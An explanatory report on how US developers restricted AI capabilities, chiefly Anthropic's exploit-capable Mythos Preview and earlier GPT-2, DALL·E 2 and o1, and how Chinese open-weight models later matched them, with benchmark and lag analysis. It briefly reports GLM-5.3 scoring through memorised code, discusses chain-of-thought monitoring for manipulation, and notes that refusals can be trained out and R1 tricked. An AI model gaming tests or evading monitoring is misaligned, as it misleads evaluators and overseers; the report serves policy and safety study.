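# Non-US releases of AI capabilities that US developers had restricted, and whether restraint by one side works

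## How AI capabilities are restricted, and how a match is measured

AI companies sometimes withhold a model, or some of its abilities, from general use because they judge that it could do serious harm if misused. Most of the recent cases concern software security. A model that can find a flaw in a program and write an exploit (working code that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised control or access) is useful both to the people who maintain the program and to anyone who wants to break into it. On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave it only to selected organisations. On 14 August the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, which has some of the same abilities. About two weeks later Z.ai put it online for anyone to download.

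*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of these months, reports that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, which gave them a head start on attackers. In the company's view, models of similar ability had arrived without meaningful safeguards by late September. Whether holding the model back achieved anything depends on how similar the downloadable model is, how much later it came, and what defenders did in the meantime. The first two can be measured, though less precisely than headlines about Chinese models "matching" American ones suggest.

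### Four kinds of restriction

A developer can choose not to release a model. OpenAI did this for most of 2019 with the largest version of GPT-2, a program that continued a text from its opening lines. A developer can also grant vetted access, which lets only organisations it has checked use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing.

A developer can instead sell a model to everyone with safeguards such as trained refusals, request filters, monitoring and bans for abusive users. It can also combine vetted access and safeguards on the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5 to the public and gives vetted organisations Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards removed, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

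Finally, a government can order a restriction. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend foreign access to Mythos and Fable, as Cyber Security News reported. Unlike the other restrictions, a government order cannot be lifted by the company in response to lost sales or a competitor's actions.

All of these restrictions are unilateral restraint when a company or country acts without agreement from its rivals, but companies and countries have different rivals. A restriction by Anthropic alone can fail because of OpenAI, even if no foreign developer is involved. This partly happened within weeks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a long simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10.

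GPT-5.5 did not fully undo Anthropic's restriction. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared results across about fifteen security tests and found that the version of Mythos Preview given to Glasswing members was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits. GPT-5.5 is also a closed model, available only through a service its developer controls, so OpenAI could keep filters on the public version and ban users. Anthropic lost some of its exclusivity, but US developers still controlled who could use the capability. When a Chinese developer later releases a comparable model for download, the main loss is that control. A country's restraint holds only if every capable developer inside it takes part, willingly or under orders, and developers outside it are unable or unwilling to catch up.

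### Why a download cannot be recalled

An open-weight model has numerical parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the benefits. Users can run the model without sending data to the provider, and adapt it to their own work. The developer cannot change or retire a copy they have downloaded, and some kinds of safety research require the weights.

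The same properties rule out most safeguards. Monitoring, request filters and user bans all work on requests that pass through the developer's servers, and requests to a model on a private machine never reach those servers. A developer can tighten the filters on its own service after discovering a weakness, or withdraw the service, but it can't do either to copies that other people hold. There are many such copies of GLM-5.3, whose page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3*, showed about 410,000 downloads in a single month.

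A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, but anyone who holds the weights can train them out. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on GLM-5.3's predecessor, therefore treats its refusal tests as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. Even with its refusals intact, GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that required it to build an exploit step by step, though it turned down most openly malicious questions.

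An open-weight developer can still choose when to release a model's weights, and can limit access to vetted users until then. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it released the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### What counts as a match

The loosest claim of a match is that two models have equal average scores across subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. This is weak evidence that they match in a restricted ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but similar in security work to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released two months later.

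In security, finding flaws and building exploits are separate skills, and an attacker needs both. Epoch AI found much weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws than in building exploits. The security startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one low-severity flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI also noted that Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, so this funding may explain much of the surge in newly reported flaws in spring 2026.

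*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, explains that their main concern was Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one. The ability to find flaws was already fairly common, so a rival model would undercut the reason for the restriction if it matched Mythos Preview at developing exploits, not just at finding flaws.

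Reliability also matters, because small differences in accuracy per step compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently and without retries. It completes about 52% of its attempts. At 95% per step it completes about 19%, and at 90% about 3%. Real models do retry, so their completion rates are higher, but two models that perform almost equally on short tasks can still differ widely on a whole operation. One success in ten attempts shows that a model can do something, but the failure rate matters more to an attacker who has only one chance at a target.

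### Three tests

Three tests carry most of the comparisons between Chinese and US models in 2026, and each covers a different part of an attack.

CyberGym is the benchmark that people most often misdescribe. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 already repaired flaws from 188 open-source projects. In the main version of the test, the model receives the unrepaired code and a written description of the flaw, often with its approximate location and cause. It must then confirm this known flaw by producing an input that crashes the unrepaired version but not the repaired one. A harder setting omits the description, but the headline scores do not come from it. Z.ai nonetheless presents its CyberGym score as a result in "vulnerability discovery".

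Similar scores on CyberGym are weak evidence that two models match in anything else. The test covers only memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not, and mostly in C and C++. Crashing a program also falls well short of breaking into it. Scores have also bunched near the top. The best result that Wang and colleagues reported was 22%, but by August 2026 Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 listed eight models between 77.2% and 84.5%. On that page, GLM-5.2 trails Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by less than one point on CyberGym (77.2 to 78.1) but by almost sixteen on ExploitBench (24.4 to 40.0). Epoch AI regards CyberGym as essentially exhausted, partly because about 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw.

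ExploitBench starts roughly where CyberGym stops. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, took 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs the flaw, and has up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. Automatic checks then look for 16 separate capabilities, arranged as a ladder:

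| Stage | What the model has to show | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Its input reaches the flawed code | 2 |
| Triggering | The flaw causes a crash or other visible fault | 3 |
| Control inside V8 | It can read and write memory within V8's protective enclosure, the sandbox | 4 |
| Control outside the sandbox | It can read and write the rest of the process's memory | 5 |
| Takeover | It redirects the program and finally runs code of its choice ("arbitrary code execution") | 2 |

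The usual score is the share of capabilities achieved. A model that reached and triggered every flaw but built no part of an exploit would still score 5 of the 16, or 31%, so the number of flaws taken to arbitrary code execution is a better measure.

ExploitBench does not test whether a model can find a flaw, because it gives the model the patch. This is realistic for attacks on people who have not yet updated their browsers, but less so for attacks on flaws nobody knows about. The benchmark covers only one program, though an unusually well-defended one. Cheng and colleagues explain that even reaching the top level is like taking control of an entire browser tab, which does not give an attacker control of the rest of the computer.

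The Last Ones, built by AISI, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines and 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database by using stolen passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. A model's results are the average number of steps it completes and the number of runs it finishes, typically out of ten, with each run capped at 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

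This exercise favors the attacker. The attacker starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, no defensive software runs, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. According to the joint report UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the designers also deliberately built an attack path into the network, which a real company's network may not have. Success shows that a model can take over a small, badly defended network. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended one.

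A further problem with any test built from public code is that models may remember the code. The security firm Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original can spot what someone changed. Irregular had seen the same in closed models, so this inflates scores on both sides and does not necessarily favour Chinese models. Wang and colleagues had found no strong effect of this kind on CyberGym, but they tested the much weaker models of 2025.

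### Reading a lag off a test

The simplest way to measure a lag is to find an older model that performs about as well as the new one and count the months between their releases. AISI did this for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short security tasks, it performed like Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in late November, a lag of just under seven months. AISI trusts the short-task result more because it has many short tasks and only a few simulated networks. The same method gave a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

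CAISI uses a statistical method borrowed from school examinations, item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability from a large table of successes and failures, then plots it against the model's release date. On the published scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve the task about 91% of the time. A straight line fitted to the leading US models shows when they reached a given level, and a Chinese model's lag is the time from that date to its own release. The method makes good use of scattered data, but it reduces ability to one number, so a model that is excellent at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them gets a middling score.

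The measured lag depends heavily on the test used, and different figures for the same model can all be correct. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, lagged by about eight months across five subject areas. AISI found a lag of five months on short security tasks, and on The Last Ones the model scored below one seven months older.

The estimates of four to seven months also describe the past. The models that GLM-5.2 resembled were ordinary commercial ones that nobody had restricted. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in security skills, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If open models had stayed four to seven months behind the old trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. That sum deserves little weight because it mixes two organisations' tests, but it shows why the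 four-to-seven-month lag was not a forecast for Mythos Preview, as AISI said. Cheng and colleagues expected in May 2026 that models at Mythos Preview's level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months.

For a restricted model, the relevant lag is the time from its first appearance to the day others can use an equivalent. If the equivalent has open weights, that is the day the weights can be downloaded, which may be weeks after the press announcement.

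Results also depend on who runs the test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI measured it as significantly below the older Opus 4.6, using a private software-engineering test that CAISI had written itself. Developers choose which test results to publish and which settings to use, and they can train towards public tests. Still, not every figure they publish is suspect. For GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, Z.ai's page gives 24.4%, CAISI's July report 21.4%, and the joint British and American report two weeks later 24%, so a three-point difference on this test evidently isn't meaningful.

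CAISI also switched off the outer safeguards on US models before measuring their abilities, because a blocked request would otherwise count as a lack of skill. Its scores therefore reflect what those models can do without those safeguards, which is more than the public can get from them.

"Independent" here means independent of the developer. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* traces its testing of Chinese models to President Trump's AI Action Plan. When CAISI published its findings on DeepSeek, the US Commerce Secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". AISI used its own tasks and also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which supports CAISI's finding. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 belong in neither column because Anthropic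 is a competitor.

### The cases by date

| Restriction began | What US developers or the US government restricted | How | Later releases to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Largest version of GPT-2 (OpenAI), which writes text | No release until November 2019 | Outside researchers' replications, 2019 |
| April 2022 | DALL·E 2 (OpenAI), which makes images | Access by invitation | Stable Diffusion (Stability AI, UK), August 2022 |
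| September 2024 | The reasoning steps of o1 (OpenAI) | Public release with the steps hidden | DeepSeek-R1 (China), January 2025 |
| 2025 onwards | Detailed help with dangerous biology | Public release with safeguards | Chinese open-weight models, 2025–2026 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Vetted access | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China), July 2026; GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China), August 2026 |
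| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Government order against foreign access | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China), June 2026 |

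## Earlier cases: GPT-2, DALL·E 2 and OpenAI's o1

OpenAI imposed the first three restrictions in the table. Each time, someone outside the company released something comparable within about six months. The restrictions had different aims, and the first was never meant to keep rivals out for long.

### GPT-2, 2019

GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam as possible malicious uses. Because of these concerns, OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, and released a version less than a tenth of the size. The full model sometimes described fires burning under water, and only about half its samples on familiar topics were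 reasonable.

OpenAI said from the start that other researchers could reproduce its GPT-2 work. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what should be published. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that much of the language-processing community thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for media attention.

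OpenAI then released the model in stages, publishing a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million one in August and the full model on 5 November, a date that Synced (2019) confirms. Meanwhile, four research organisations studied the larger versions under agreements with the company. One reason OpenAI gave for the May release was that many others could already train a model that good.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had spent about 200 hours on a replication, using free computing from a Google research programme. Writing as ConnorJL in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy promised to release a full-size copy on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. Leahy kept to the plan after an hour's talk with OpenAI staff, but dropped it after a later conversation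 with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion of the episode, Leahy still stood by most of the case for releasing GPT-2 but had come to believe that researchers should get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before someone built something truly dangerous. The copy turned out to be weaker than the smallest model OpenAI had already released, so holding it back made no practical difference.

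Two master's students at Brown University in the United States did put a full-size copy online in late August, six months after OpenAI's announcement. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, valued the computing at about $50,000, and Google had supplied that too. The two students had not worked on language modelling before. They adapted code from GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and reported perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts real text) close to OpenAI's on most datasets. They made this comparison themselves, and OpenAI had not answered their questions about how it ran its tests.

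Most of the other groups that came close were also American. In September the US software company Salesforce published *CTRL* (2019), which had 1.63 billion parameters and was then the largest language model available to the public. The US chipmaker Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion. Outside the US, Leahy withheld his model, and the Israeli startup AI21 Labs released only a version no bigger than those already public. An agreement among US laboratories in 2019 would therefore have covered most of the organisations known to have the capability.

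The feared misuse of GPT-2 did not show up. For *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), most of them OpenAI staff, monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing GPT-2 for spam and phishing but nobody writing code for it. They attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. They cautioned that governments and sophisticated criminals do not plan their operations on public forums. They also gave up on secrecy as a strategy, because anyone motivated enough could rebuild the model from its published description.

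An absence of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the model was not worth misusing. OpenAI's own figures favour the second reading. OpenAI reported that when Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of generated text out of 10, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The 774-million model had been public since August without any visible wave of fake news, so from then until November OpenAI was withholding an improvement of 0.19 points in credibility. The full model could produce the kind of text people feared. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California trained it further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, but there was little sign that anyone else wanted to do this.

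Research on defence during the nine months had discouraging results. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time. If it were equally accurate on human writing, and one post in a hundred were machine-written, it would correctly flag 95 posts out of 10,000 and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI therefore said that detection by content alone would not be enough. The replication effort had a more lasting benefit. Gokaslan and Cohen had to rebuild OpenAI's unpublished dataset, and in 2023 their version was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

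### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, 2022

DALL·E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions. In April 2022, OpenAI opened it to about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, while others could join a waiting list. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* says the company removed the most explicit images from the training data and limited violent, hateful and adult output. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says the service rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, to reduce deception. Google was more restrictive with Imagen, a similar system it announced in May 2022. It released neither the code nor a public demonstration, citing possible misuse and the biased and pornographic material in the training data.

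Stable Diffusion came out on 22 August 2022, four and a half months after DALL·E 2. Stability AI, a London company, published it with researchers from Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich and the New York company Runway. Anyone could download the weights and run the model on a good home computer. Stability AI had also planned a gradual release, beginning with a version on its own servers, but the weights leaked 12 days after that version appeared, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

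OpenAI's secrecy could hardly have prevented this, because the Munich and Runway researchers had published the underlying method, latent diffusion, in December 2021, before OpenAI had shown DALL·E 2 to anybody. How closely Stable Diffusion matched DALL·E 2 is less clear than in the other two cases, because the preference ratings that OpenAI advertised compared DALL·E 2 with the first DALL·E, and most users judged the rival systems by eye. But Stable Diffusion could make convincing pictures of almost anything a user described, which was the ability that OpenAI and Google had restricted.

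Five weeks later OpenAI dropped its waiting list. It is tempting to read this as a surrender to competition, but the dates only partly support that:

| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|
| April | About 200 trusted users |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week |
| 20 July | Invitations to 1 million people "over the coming weeks", with paid credits |
| 22 August | (Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion) |
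| 28 September | Anyone, without a waiting list |

At the May rate, admitting a million people would have taken about 19 years, so the big change of policy was the one in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). That came a month before Stable Diffusion's weights were released, though rival image services were already on the way. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) announced the final step, by which time the company had more than 1.5 million users. Its stated reason was that experience with real users had improved its filters and its detection of misuse. Competition may well have sped up the release, but OpenAI did not say so. It also kept its filters on sexual and violent images, which a company trying only to match Stable Diffusion might have dropped.

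Stable Diffusion's filter was much easier to remove. The official software checked finished images for sexual content, but users could switch the check off by editing the code. Hobbyists soon trained the model further on pornography, and people used such versions to make sexual images of real women without their consent. Others made images of child abuse. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, found almost 3,000 AI-generated images that broke UK law and had been posted on a single dark-web forum within one month. It noted that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make the images offline, where nobody could detect them.

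OpenAI had foreseen this kind of harm, so it had removed explicit pictures from DALL·E 2's training data. Its precautions limited what people could make with DALL·E 2, but offenders now had a downloadable alternative. That alternative also gave artists and researchers a free model to build on.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1, 2024–2025

OpenAI sold access to o1's reasoning ability but withheld details of how it worked. Before it answers, the model writes out a long line of reasoning, called a chain of thought, in which it tries approaches, notices mistakes and starts again. When OpenAI launched an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, users saw the answer and a summary of the reasoning, but not the original text. OpenAI also published little about the training beyond saying that it used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes it more likely to repeat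 whatever earned a reward.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave a safety reason for hiding o1's raw reasoning from users. The reasoning might show that a model was trying to manipulate a user, but only if it had not been trained to look acceptable. OpenAI therefore wanted to leave the reasoning untouched, and it did not want users to see it in that form. The company also listed "competitive advantage" among the factors it considered.

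The monitoring argument is a reason not to shape the reasoning text through training, but a developer could follow it and still publish the text. To justify hiding the text, OpenAI needed its other considerations, which were how unfiltered reasoning might affect users' experience of the product and what competitors might do with it.

The programmer Simon Willison took the phrase to mean that OpenAI did not want competitors to train on reasoning it had paid to develop. The full reasoning is much better material for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) than a correct answer alone, because it shows each step, including the wrong turns. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) also complained that customers were paying for text they could not read. He expected other laboratories, including those that publish their weights, to start reproducing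 the results.

The Hangzhou company DeepSeek did so in ten weeks. DeepSeek (2024) put a preview online on 20 November that displayed its reasoning as it worked. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that the preview solved 52.5% of problems from AIME, a difficult US school mathematics competition, against 44.6% for o1-preview. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, followed on 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek (2025) released the model's weights and a technical report, under a licence that lets anyone use the model commercially and train other models on its outputs.

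The two companies published these scores:

| Test | o1-preview | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 92.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

These are the developers' own results, and each company set up its programming contests differently. The o1 figures are from September, while DeepSeek claimed parity with a later version. R1's lead on AIME amounts to less than one question on a 15-question paper, and on science it trailed even o1-preview. R1 can fairly be described as about as good as o1, with different strengths and weaknesses. It was also far cheaper, at $2.19 per million tokens of output compared with $60 for o1, according to VentureBeat.

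DeepSeek also published the method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with an ordinary language model and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. Each attempt earned a reward *r*, mainly for a correct final answer, and training then compared it with the other attempts in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

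If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are right, and a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. Although nobody showed the model how to reason, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, and its reasoning grew longer and began to include checking and backtracking. The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek made R1 by adding a few thousand readable examples and further rounds of training.

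If this account is complete, hiding o1's reasoning protected very little, because DeepSeek did not need it. OpenAI had already told its competitors the most useful thing, that reinforcement learning on long reasoning works and that results keep improving with more computing. But the account may be incomplete. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train their starting model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they deny including such text on purpose. US companies have since accused DeepSeek of deliberate distillation.

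A revised version of the DeepSeek paper warns that users can trick R1 into giving plans for making explosives, and that its better reasoning makes such plans more workable. OpenAI had not given such risks as reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. It was concerned about monitoring. For R1's final version, Guo and colleagues scored the reasoning as well as the answer for harmlessness and rewarded the reasoning for keeping to one language, which is the kind of training OpenAI had said it would avoid. Such training makes reasoning more pleasant to read but a less trustworthy record of what the model is doing. Researchers gained thousands of pages of visible reasoning to study, though the training had already tidied up some of it.

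### Predicted harms and mixed motives

OpenAI's predictions were most accurate for DALL·E 2. It expected people to want sexual images, and they did, though the worst abuse came through another developer's model. Its concerns about GPT-2 were premature. It was reasonable to fear that language models in general would be used for spam and propaganda, but in 2019 GPT-2 wrote too unreliably to be much use to a propagandist. With o1, the loss OpenAI could most easily have predicted was commercial, and it came within months, when DeepSeek offered similar results at less than a twentieth of the price.

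OpenAI's motives for restricting its models became more commercial over time. Withholding GPT-2 brought the company publicity, as critics said, but it released the full model and code in November 2019, which suggests it wasn't protecting a product. The motives for restricting DALL·E 2 are harder to separate, because a waiting list helps a company study misuse but also helps it manage limited computing capacity before selling a service. By July 2022 OpenAI was charging $15 for 115 prompts, and when it opened the service to everybody in September, it did not release the weights. OpenAI cited both safety and competition as reasons for hiding o1's reasoning. R1's release left the safety reason unchanged but weakened the competitive one, because rivals could now download a model that showed its reasoning and a paper explaining how to train one.

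## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted access from April 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic had not trained specifically to break into software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and unsupervised work. The same improvements make it better at repairing flaws. Anthropic therefore couldn't simply leave out the hacking ability, and anyone who bought the model for ordinary programming would also have got a capable attack tool.

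Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to make it crash. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but maintainers now rely on them. Anthropic worried about the period before defenders catch up. Maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, so a public release in April would have let attackers use it to look for the rest.

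### From finding a flaw to using it

Anthropic's researchers put a program's source code in an environment cut off from the internet and asked the model in a one-paragraph prompt to find a security flaw. The model ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain one, and separate copies then worked down the list. Each copy read the code, guessed at flaws, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. A final copy discarded reports of real but trivial bugs.

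The oldest flaw it found this way was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A computer that receives data over the internet tells the sender which stretches have arrived, and a sender running OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible, but not the start. Mythos Preview found that a start position about 2 billion bytes from any real one would overflow the arithmetic, so OpenBSD would treat it as lying both before the gap and after the last byte received. OpenBSD would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crash. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

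Mythos Preview could not always do more than crash a program. For example, it failed to build a working exploit for a flaw it had found in software that keeps virtual machines apart on shared computers. But it wrote an exploit that gave an attacker without a password full control of file servers running the FreeBSD operating system. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for exploits in the evening and had a complete one by morning.

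Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, could rarely do anything like this:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: attempts that produced a working exploit | 2 | 181 |
| About 7,000 entry points in open-source programs: targets fully taken over | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench: flaws taken to arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym: exploits using the intended flaw, of 898 | 15 | 157 |
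| The Last Ones: average steps completed, of 32 | 16 | 22 |

The first two rows come from Carlini and colleagues, the next two from Cheng and colleagues, and the last from AISI. The Firefox result is the most striking and should be read with the most care. Opus 4.6 had several hundred attempts, and the figure of 181 is the number of successful attempts, not of different flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws. The exploits worked in a JavaScript shell, which runs the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, so they did not take over a complete browser.

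ExploitBench is harder because it leaves V8's defences switched on. Its figure of 21 combines up to six attempts at each flaw. No other model succeeded on any flaw under the same conditions, though one succeeded on 2 of 41 when run with its developer's own software. For one flaw, Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the benchmark's creators, had once discussed the technique it used with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex. ExploitGym covers a wider range of software, including the Linux kernel, but limits the model to two hours and turns the defences off.

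Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, although the ExploitBench team checked the results and transcripts. AISI ran its tests independently. The first version of Mythos Preview it tested solved 73% of expert-level tasks, a type of task no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that includes industrial equipment, where it got stuck in the office-computing part. A newer version later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

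Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend. Much of that lead comes from large gains on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's networks and a test of stealing from smart contracts. The estimate therefore mostly reflects how well the model exploits flaws rather than how well it finds them.

### What cheaper models could already find

Sceptics have a better case on finding flaws. The model had modest results on curl, and Daniel Stenberg, the library's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had. AISLE's small models recognised flaws, which is easier than searching a large program for them. But a defender can run many copies of a cheap, weaker model over the same code, which can make up some of the difference. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that by June some open models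 were finding bugs at a similar level.

Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations and found that they exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May, though Glasswing's funding may explain much of that rise. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, but the model found no new kinds of flaw at Mozilla.

Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage at finding flaws was that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. The claim about severity looks weaker now. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical and confirmed that level for only 62%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws in Anthropic's public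 records that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Maintainers handle serious reports first, so an overstated rating wastes their time.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to organisations whose software many others depend on, so that they could start securing it before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven founding partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In addition to the usage credits, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The restricted model was still a commercial product,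 for which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out.

OpenAI was not among the partners, an absence the Council on Foreign Relations called conspicuous, although Google, also a competitor, was a founding partner. On launch day Willison wrote that it would be great to see OpenAI involved, because its GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws and better models were coming.

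The first group also included few organisations from power, water, healthcare or communications. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 members in more than 15 countries, many of them from those industries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, the White House had urged the company not to widen access, citing national security, but Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government before the expansion.

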